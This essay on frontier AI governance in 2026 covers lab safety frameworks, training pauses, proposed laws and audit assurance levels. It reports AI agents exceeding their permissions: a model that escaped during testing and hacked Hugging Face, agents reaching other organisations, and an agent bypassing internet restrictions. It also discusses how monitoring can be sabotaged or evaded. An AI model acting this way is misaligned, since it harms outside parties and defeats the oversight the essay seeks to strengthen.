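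AI Lab Watch documented that labs have written conditional rules of this kind into their policies. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it could "rigorously confirm" that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It promised to announce the change and to remain stricter than that competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its own measures only if others did the same, and Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without them. In the example, such rules work because each lab can see the other. AI Lab Watch noted that real labs cannot easily prove how secure they are even when they want to, and Brundage et al. (2026), in a paper on audits, found that outsiders in general have no reliable way to check labs' claims.

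### What became of the companies' promises

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for detecting dangerous abilities in its models and adding safeguards to match. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to have one, and four more joined later, but only twelve had published theirs when METR counted in 2025. The frameworks are a fair test of Brundage's account because each is a lab's attempt to commit itself to a level of safety.

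OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing "high"-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same changes as a sharper focus with stronger requirements. Some requirements did become more specific, but the clause about rivals makes OpenAI's caution depend on its least careful competitor.

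Anthropic had made stronger commitments than the other labs. Its first policy, in September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that unconditional promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

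Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a reason that matches the two-lab example. He told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The same article cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies as soon as they became inconvenient. Someone who co-wrote the blog post that first proposed such policies has come to a similar view, writing in *Have we already lost* that voluntary promises by single companies "seem unlikely to hold".

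In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that people had made important decisions in reliance on the old promises. He is right that rewriting them damages trust, and the rewrite is the clearest evidence from these years for Brundage's claim that labs cannot credibly commit. But the new version's process has some advantages, since a lab that publishes its reasoning is easier to check, even if it has promised less. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance, the power to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

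OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security. This obligation is harder to drop because the company accepted it in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it the most important of the 20 concessions the two states won when OpenAI restructured. It counts in favour of readiness on paper and bears on culture at the top of the company, but outsiders rarely see how directors reach their decisions.

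### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the hack of Hugging Face began during a test of its models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its agents had reached other organisations, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also names Meta.

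These incidents count heavily against the labs' safety processes. TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, according to TNW's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The episode supports Brundage's case for judging companies, because the OpenAI model was unreleased and an inspection timed to its launch would have come too late. It is weaker evidence about weight security, since the incidents involved agents misusing access during tests, not thieves copying a model.

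Whether OpenAI had also broken its own rules became a dispute over wording. In February 2026, safety experts had said that the company skipped safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) noted that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly did so for days. An assessor checking compliance, as Brundage proposes, would first have to settle what the policy meant.

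In the same weeks, OpenAI divided its Preparedness team's work among senior staff, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. TNW concluded that no single team now has the whole picture. This counts only modestly against the company's processes, because the work continued.

### The pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks and had put its largest training run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was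 the first time the company had paused any development over safety. New monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

This pause is the best evidence that a framework can bind a lab. OpenAI reached a threshold it had set for itself and gave up time and computing power, with no sign that a law required it to. The pause can fit Brundage's account of corner-cutting, because the payoffs had probably changed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for urgency, though the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. In the two-lab example, if the damage that a careless lab does to itself rises from 2 to more than 6, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. A public scandal can have that effect for a while.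 The pause came more than seven months after the date by which Brundage had wanted dramatic improvements, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that had triggered the pause.

More pauses followed. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that in September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Later that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October,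 after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

The shelved release reflects well on OpenAI's processes, since testing found a problem and the company gave up a launch because of it. The second pause is more ambiguous, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to stop but also that the safeguards it had added in August were not enough a month later.

Restraint at two leading labs does not mean the whole industry is restrained. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI says it will advocate for international agreement on how to decide "when and how development should slow or stop". Such an agreement would be a shared version of the conditional rule.

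### Whether staff can speak

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in his newsletter as a request for the US government's help in pacing AI progress. The statement is the best news of the period on Brundage's fourth requirement, because 867 people gave their names. The other 267 signed anonymously, which may reflect fear of their employers or ordinary caution. Some AI company employees have also funded outside scrutiny by donating to Brundage's institute. The Decoder quotes him as saying that they "know where the bodies are buried".

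Other evidence points the opposite way. Mowshowitz's newsletter mentions Wall Street Journal coverage of OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. Nobody should call the firings retaliation without knowing the reasons, but colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern will have noticed them. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, an arrangement it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that staff said something the company would not confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but found that it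 fell short of Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

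## Standards and incentives for frontier labs

When labs paused work in 2026, they did so under rules they had written themselves and could rewrite. A year earlier, in the June 2025 essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage had set out what would make restraint depend less on the labs' own choices. He broke down the vague question of how AI governance is going into three conditions, so that people could judge progress on each:

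- Standards: a detailed account, agreed between the parties, of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable AI.
- Incentives: reasons for the leading companies to follow the standards.
- Evidence: grounds for competitors, governments and the public to believe that the companies are following them.

### How the conditions depend on one another

Brundage treats standards, incentives and evidence as a set, and later failures support this view. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex because the standard was ambiguous, and Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law penalised doing so. Labs distrust one another because they lack evidence.

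The invented example of two labs shows how the conditions fit together. Each lab gained 4 by cutting corners, whatever its rival did. Suppose a government now imposes a fine F for carelessness. Inspectors catch a careless lab with probability p, but they also wrongly fine a careful lab with probability q. A careless lab then pays pF on average and a careful one pays qF, so taking care is worthwhile only if:

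(p − q) × F > 4

Fines give labs a reason to be careful. Good evidence makes inspectors more likely to fine careless labs, and a clear standard makes them less likely to fine careful ones. If being careful costs a lab 4 units, and inspectors fine half of all careless labs and no careful ones, any fine above 8 makes being careful worthwhile. If vague rules lead them to fine 30% of careful labs as well, the fine must exceed 20. If they cannot tell careful labs from careless ones, they fine both at the same rate, and no fine will work.

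Brundage calls his list incomplete. He also wants technical methods for making AI safe, investment in society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, ways to share information about incidents, and a way to identify the leading developers, such as tracking high-end chips. The technical methods matter most, because a standard can require only what engineers know how to do. A lab could comply with every rule and still not be ready in the sense of his 2024 post.

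### What a standard has to settle

Brundage uses "standards" to cover any set of best practices that companies could act on, as well as the technical documents that standards organisations publish, which he says are often paywalled and little read. His examples from other industries are the limits on contaminants in food and the required tests for aircraft. He thinks a standard for AI should be precise where companies need predictability and flexible elsewhere, and that experts should keep revising it.

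Safety standards are harder to set for AI than for food. Toxicologists can estimate how much of a contaminant makes people ill, but nobody knows how much testing makes a model safe. Whoever sets a standard for frontier labs therefore has to decide which companies it covers, which harms count and how much protection is enough, and revisit those decisions as models improve.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most developed attempt to set standards for frontier labs. The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which for now means roughly those trained with the most computing power. The Code explains how to meet these duties. According to interface's *From Code to Compliance*, 13 scientists led the drafting over eleven months, with input from more than 1,000 participants. The Code is voluntary,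 but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

Brundage commented on the first draft in November 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center. Brundage and Ball, in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the list of systemic risks was too long, because a company cannot measure a model's effect on "society as a whole" before releasing it. They would have kept five risks that a lab can test for in advance:

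- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation

They also found it perverse that the draft asked less of a company if another company had already released a similar model without harm, since that company's precautions might be why nothing had gone wrong.

In his January 2025 *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage argued that the Code was neither toothless nor impossible to comply with. He estimated that a big company already taking reasonable care would need at most one extra program manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the provisions on systemic risk. He made an exception for a target that, for the highest risks, set the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities at 75% of those spent on the company's largest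 non-safety project. He recommended dropping the target because that project might involve hundreds of people.

Brundage also thought a badly chosen target could distort the evidence. The draft counted it as a success if assessments of a company's compliance "yield a positive result", which gave the company a reason to steer its assessors, perhaps unintentionally. He expected honest assessments to be mixed. Another rule seemed backwards to him because it required staff to attack-test a risky model if the company kept control of it and could withdraw it, but not if the company published the weights for anyone to use. He blamed legislators for treating small businesses and open source as "basically untouchable".

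Security is the only area where Brundage made a concrete proposal for how much protection is enough. He suggested matching a company's defences to the cost of its model and the budgets of its likely attackers. If the rules applied to models costing about a billion dollars, he thought companies should plan to reach level 5 on RAND's scale eventually. He admitted that the rule is rough, but it sets a standard where the draft relied on each company's expectations about who might attack it.

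The drafters did not have the power to close one gap. Under the Act, a company does not have to tell the EU about a model it does not intend to put on the European market. But thieves could steal such a model, an army could use it, or it could cause an accident inside the lab. Brundage expected unreported models to account for a growing share of the risk. The Hugging Face hack has since shown that an unreleased model can do harm.

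Brundage also wanted the EU to update the Code every quarter and give companies another quarter to adapt. Two months earlier, he and Ball had suggested annual updates. Quarterly revision suits the pace of AI better, but the EU could hardly consult 1,000 participants four times a year. Someone has to revise the standard more quickly, and Ball thinks the government should not be the one to do it.

### Fines and other pressures

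Brundage favors an act of Congress that fines companies for violating a specific set of safety and security standards and encourages them to report mistakes honestly. He prefers a federal law to a patchwork of state laws or relying on the EU to set rules for American companies, though he wants Congress to learn from both.

A fine large enough to deter violations can also discourage labs from reporting them. Suppose the fine in the two-lab example is 20 and inspectors catch one careless lab in four. A lab that hides a violation expects to pay 5, so it will report the violation only if the fine for a reported violation is below 5. But if that fine is below 4, a lab can profit by cutting corners and confessing. A law could avoid this narrow range by forgiving honest mistakes, from which nobody gains, and punishing deliberate shortcuts in full. Inspectors would then need evidence from inside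 the company to tell the two apart.

Brundage accepts that others may prefer rewards to penalties, or private pressure to public. He lists several alternatives:

- Governments and companies could buy only from labs that meet the standards.
- Investors and lenders could check a lab's safety before they commit large sums.
- Insurers could charge careful labs less.
- Consumers could choose products with the help of independent ratings.
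- Countries that import restricted goods, such as advanced chips, could have to accept conditions.

Brundage would use several kinds of pressure at once. A lab that captures one regulator would still face the others, and a lab that isn't deterred by lawsuits may care about its insurance premiums. He would also like some of these pressures to set a minimum standard and others to reward labs for exceeding it.

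Most of the private pressures are weak when the damage falls on the public, as most of it does in the two-lab example, because customers, investors and insurers care mainly about losses to themselves or to the company. They will largely ignore harm to strangers unless the law makes the company pay for it. Insurance has another problem, which Ball describes in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He says no insurer wants to cover frontier AI because nobody can model the risks in numbers. Brundage doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success. Procurement is more promising, since governments are large customers and can decide what to buy without regulating anyone else. Private pressure still works best as a supplement to fines, which is how Brundage would use it.

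### Ball's private governance

Ball wants government to oversee the regulators and leave the regulating to private bodies. He published a plan in March 2025 under the title *Putting private governance into action*, and a longer version followed in April. In Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the plan works like this:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission, which licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
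2. Each private body writes its own standards and audits its client companies once a year.
3. AI companies choose whether to join, and which body to join.
4. A certified company gets a safe harbour: people harmed when users misuse its models cannot sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for injury and damage.
5. A company that acts recklessly or deceitfully, or is grossly negligent, loses this protection.
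6. If a private body neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection.

The last rule is meant to stop labs from choosing the most lenient body. Ball illustrated it with two imaginary companies, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, certified by the same lax body. Ganthropic leaves a known weakness unfixed to save computing power, and attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The body loses its licence, so BlopenAI loses its protection too, although it did nothing wrong. A lab therefore has a reason to avoid a body that lets its rivals misbehave.

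Brundage responded within weeks in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, where he published an online copy of the March plan with his comments and some of Ball's replies. He found much in the plan appealing and thought AI policy was urgent enough to justify seriously considering ideas that might pass in the political climate of the time. But he wrote his comments quickly, was not sure he endorsed them all, and left the discussion without a conclusion. The two men's other writings are a better guide to their settled positions.

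Brundage and Ball both want rules for the few companies at the frontier and inspections of labs by outside experts. Both also prefer to regulate the company instead of the model, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Brundage says that private bodies could develop the standards, possibly in a regulatory market like the one Ball proposes. Ball concedes that a federal agency would probably license such bodies better than a state could, and says that he proposed state laws only because Congress seemed unlikely to act.

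Ball has the stronger argument on who should write the rules. He points out that governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their own agencies. Both parties support the controls on chip exports, for example, but the bureau that enforces them has old computer systems and too little money. He also fears that a single AI regulator would give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby for restrictions. But his plan still needs a commission competent enough to spot a lax private body. One of his readers, who works in mortgage finance, described the same problem in that industry, where an understaffed government mortgage agency had attracted smaller, financially weaker lenders.

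Brundage's argument about compulsion is stronger. Under Ball's plan a lab can decline to join, or join and later leave, and the labs least worried about lawsuits have the least reason to take part. Ball replies that lawsuits are among the most severe risks frontier labs face, so protection from them is valuable. But he also told a reader that companies tend to ignore liabilities large enough to bankrupt them. If he is right, protection from such liabilities will not persuade a lab to join, and the plan's incentive is weakest for the catastrophes that most concern Brundage.

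The argument over lawsuits is more evenly balanced. Ball thinks that judges and juries are poorly placed to settle technical questions on which experts disagree, and that fear of lawsuits can make a company keep quiet about a danger it has discovered so that it can later claim nobody could have foreseen the harm. His readers answered that liability makes companies look for risks that no standard lists, and that certifiers face the same unknowns as insurers. Ball has suggested a compromise in which the safe harbour covers only harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Companies could then still be sued over a disaster, though the threat may not deter a company that cannot pay. Brundage's fines, by contrast, can be imposed without limiting the right to sue.

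The March version of the plan protected companies from all tort claims in the state, while the April version covered only misuse by customers. Under the April version, a lab would remain liable if its own model escaped during testing and attacked someone, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from a claim over the 2026 Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, opposes "blanket safe harbors." That weakens the political case for Ball's bargain, since one of the companies he hoped to attract has publicly rejected its main reward.

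### The law in December 2026

Measured against Brundage's conditions, the laws and agreements on frontier labs compare roughly as follows.

| | Standards | Incentives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Detailed, but limited to models for the EU market | Large fines | Reports to the EU and some outside assessment |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Largely the labs' own published plans | Penalties, small in California | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
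| White House Accord | Broad promises | No legal penalty | An outside auditor, if the companies keep their word |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | National requirements | Fines, prosecution and suspension of work | Audits by licensed assessors |

The EU comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, after the Commission and the member states' AI Board had approved the Code, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power that began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A lab with sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is enough to influence its decisions if violations are reasonably likely to be discovered. The EU is weaker on evidence, since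 people were still debating the role of outside assessors in 2025, and on the reach of its standards, which leave a gap for models kept off the European market.

US states acted before Congress. After vetoing an earlier safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Brundage reviewed a draft. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. In its blueprint, OpenAI treats the three as an emerging consensus and asks Congress to build on them. Its proposed minimum requirements for a federal law include risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, incident reports, security for unreleased weights, whistleblower protections and annual audits.

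That list is a company's proposal, and some state laws omit parts of it. SB 53, as Newsom signed it in 2025, does not require an outside audit and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a lab that raises billions. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

State laws built on company frameworks improve on the labs' earlier promises because a lab can face a penalty for breaking its own published rules. But a lab can still publish weaker rules, so these laws do more for evidence than for standards. California's legislature also passed two bills on outside assessment, which OpenAI endorsed in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors and AB 1405 would set rules on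 auditors' independence. SB 813 resembles the first step of Ball's plan.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could supply useful evidence, but the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment. The accord also does not specify how safe a model must be.

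The federal bill closest to Brundage's preference is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and other cosponsors. A lab's duties would grow with its size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess labs. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

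The bill borrows from both sides of the 2025 debate. Like Ball, its sponsors would have government license private assessors, and like Brundage, they would make participation compulsory and punish violations. Whether the bill would supply a real standard depends on how it defines its terms, especially "imminent catastrophic risk". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the enforceability of OpenAI's blueprint depends on defining its key terms.

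Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package the bill came from would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Trahan's office says that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brundage wanted one federal law in place of a patchwork, but if Congress displaces the state laws before federal officials have written their standards and licensed any assessors, labs will temporarily face fewer rules than they do now.

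### The newly elected Congress

Saxena reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will have a majority in both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's commentary after the midterm elections. If every Democrat voted for a bill on frontier labs, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. He thinks it would be much harder to override a presidential veto, which would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

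A veto is a real possibility. In September, after leading AI executives had called for slower development, Trump dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", WLRN reported. But Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost as large a share of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow AI down. Some Republican senators are also pushing for action. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

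Wiblin identifies four things Congress can do despite the threat of a veto. It can pass measures that are popular in both parties, such as better protection of model weights. It can attach funding for AI oversight to bills a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the defence budget. Senators can block nominees whose views on AI they reject, and committees can make company staff answer questions under oath. Most of these steps would add evidence, since the measures he thinks might win very large majorities include mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Requiring labs to secure their weights before they train more powerful models would go further, because it would set a standard with a serious consequence for missing it.

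Maria Cantwell of Washington, who could chair the Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology, has a plan that would do more on standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes it as federal safety standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm, with independent audits to check that companies meet them before releasing a model. The plan is still a framework, and a bill based on it would meet the same veto.

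Wiblin does not think the measures available now would be enough. He expects that only another shock, at least as alarming to the public as the Hugging Face hack, would change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. After such a shock, he expects many legislators new to the subject to write rules quickly under pressure from an angry public, so he urges specialists to draft good legislation in advance.

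## Audits as evidence of what labs do

A fine deters a careless lab only if inspectors can recognise carelessness. In the invented example of the two labs, no fine worked when inspectors penalised careful and careless labs at the same rate. Outsiders therefore need a way to check a lab's claims about safety and security. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage named three: transparency from the lab, external assessment, and protection for whistleblowers.

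### Publication and silence

Transparency is the least expensive kind of evidence for a lab to provide and the weakest, because a lab that takes few precautions can publish much the same claims as one that takes many, while saving money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that labs are often right to keep details secret, because a full account of a safeguard can help people break it. Even reports on outside testing provided little evidence at the end of 2025. Some labs mentioned evaluators without naming them, and most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. Still, published claims give assessors something specific to check.

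The strength of Brundage's argument that employees' silence can also be evidence depends on how likely they are to speak up. Let P be the chance that a lab is flagrantly breaking its own rules, and r the chance that somebody would report it in that case. If no report comes, and nobody makes false ones, the chance of a violation falls to:

P × (1 − r) / (1 − P × r)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab has committed a violation, before considering whether any employee has reported one. Where the law protects employees well, the chance that someone would report a violation might be 80%, and silence lowers the chance of a violation to about 8%. Where employees fear for their jobs, the chance of a report might be only 10%, and silence lowers the chance of a violation only to about 28%, so it is weak evidence that the lab complied.

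Employees' silence is evidence only about problems they have noticed, and outsiders have to guess how likely employees are to speak up about those. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers probably made its employees less likely to do so, because the ostensible reason, according to Mowshowitz, was that the researchers had shared information improperly in a safety collaboration with outsiders.

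### Safety cases

An assessor needs more than a bare claim to test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use such arguments. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can attack a particular step. A lab that claims nobody can steal its model weights might argue as follows:

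- The lab knows where every copy of the weights is.
- Only approved people and programs can read a copy.
- Nobody can move a copy out without setting off an alarm.
- Somebody will act on the alarm before the transfer finishes.

An inventory could support the first step, access logs the second, and a mock theft the third and fourth. The claim fails if any step fails. A cap on outgoing traffic, which Brundage proposed in 2025, would help with the fourth step because it would slow a theft and leave time to respond.

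Most safety cases concern one system. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case", which would combine evidence about everything a lab runs into one picture of its risk. The idea extends Brundage's argument for judging companies, but it is still a research goal without a worked-out method. They justify it with four ways in which an accurate finding about a part can mislead people about the whole:

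- An auditor examines the flagship product while an internal tool has far broader permissions.
- The lab changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, and the tested version no longer matches the one in use.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a well-behaved chatbot gains the ability to run programs over many hours.
- The public service is well defended, but the servers that store the weights are not.

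### What auditors would examine

Brundage and his co-authors propose audits that would check whether a lab's claims are true and judge its systems and practices against laws, industry best practice and the lab's own policies. Because some of these standards come from outside the lab, a lab could not pass just by writing itself a weak policy.

The proposal applies to companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly to those that keep their weights private. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it missed only incidents without very significant harm and those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. This is reassuring about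 familiar harms, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers a new kind of catastrophe.

Auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a lab cannot account for how it used its chips, it may have trained an undisclosed model or may not know what its staff are doing. Interviews and decision records show who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so. These sources also help auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive.

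At a minimum, auditors would be able to send a model many questions. For stronger conclusions, they would need to look inside it, retrain it, or test a version without its safeguards to see the worst it could do. They would also need incident reports, meeting notes and access to staff.

Labs have good reasons to worry about letting outsiders see all this. Brundage and colleagues take most of their proposed safeguards from other industries. Auditors can work at the lab or on devices that it monitors. As in company mergers, a small "clean team" can see the secrets and pass on only its conclusions. Secure enclaves, parts of a chip that keep a computation private even from the machine's owner, could let a lab and an auditor run a test together without showing each other their data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial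 use. The company's board would get the full report and the public a redacted version.

Auditors also need secrecy, because a lab that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

When a lab refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see, as accounting standards already allow. If refusing has no consequences, careful and careless labs will both refuse, and readers will learn little from a refusal. Counting unexplained refusals against labs gives those with nothing to hide a reason to open their files.

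An audit can also go out of date in days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. A certificate would list its assumptions and become invalid when one of them stopped being true.

### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the lab is. The costs below are rough estimates from the same January 2026 paper.

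| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can use | What a reader can conclude | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to versions of one system, and the company's statements | Auditors found no glaring problem with that system | Anything the company conceals, and most of what it does elsewhere |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems, logs, safety cases, interviews | The company did what it said in the areas auditors sampled | Problems elsewhere, and lasting deception |
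| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, record or employee, with continuous monitoring | Most corner-cutting and concealment would have come to light | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, several audit teams and surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

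The claim "our weights are secure against theft" illustrates the difference between the levels. It is too vague to audit until the lab specifies what kind of thief it means, so suppose it claims that a well-funded criminal gang could not copy the weights.

At AAL-1 the auditor queries the model, reads the documents the lab supplies and interviews a few key people. Querying a model doesn't show where its weights are stored, so the auditor mostly has to rely on what the lab says about that. A reader of the audit can conclude that the lab has a security policy, that somebody is responsible for it, and that nothing in the documents contradicts the lab's account.

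At AAL-2 the auditor can compare the list of people who can read the weights with the list of people who should be able to. The auditor can also sample logs for unapproved transfers, read about past incidents and hire penetration testers to attempt a theft. If nothing turns up, a reader can conclude that the defences worked wherever the auditors looked. Thieves might still reach a copy that the lab placed in a customer's data centre and the auditors didn't sample.

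At AAL-3, auditors can inspect every place where the weights are kept, and monitoring continues for years. A reader can conclude that the defences work throughout the company and that the lab would find it hard to hide a theft. But auditors still rely on the monitoring system, so a thief who controlled it could copy the weights without leaving a trace.

AAL-4 removes most of the need to trust the lab. Nobody can alter the logs without leaving evidence, and chips provide cryptographic proof of which software they are running. Auditors take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Several teams that share no tools check one another's work and arrive with little notice, and employees can earn a bounty for revealing a theft. A reader can believe the claim without trusting the lab, unless someone has found a flaw in the cryptography or a trick the designers did not foresee.

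An audit can have a high assurance level and still reach a bad verdict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security reviews had put both labs at or just below level three on a five-level scale. If that is correct, an AAL-4 audit would show almost beyond doubt that neither lab could keep out a determined state. A government would learn much more from that audit than from an AAL-1 report that found no glaring problem.

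In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. On Brundage's own forecast, the strongest audits would become possible only just before superhuman AI arrives, and any delay in funding would make them too late.

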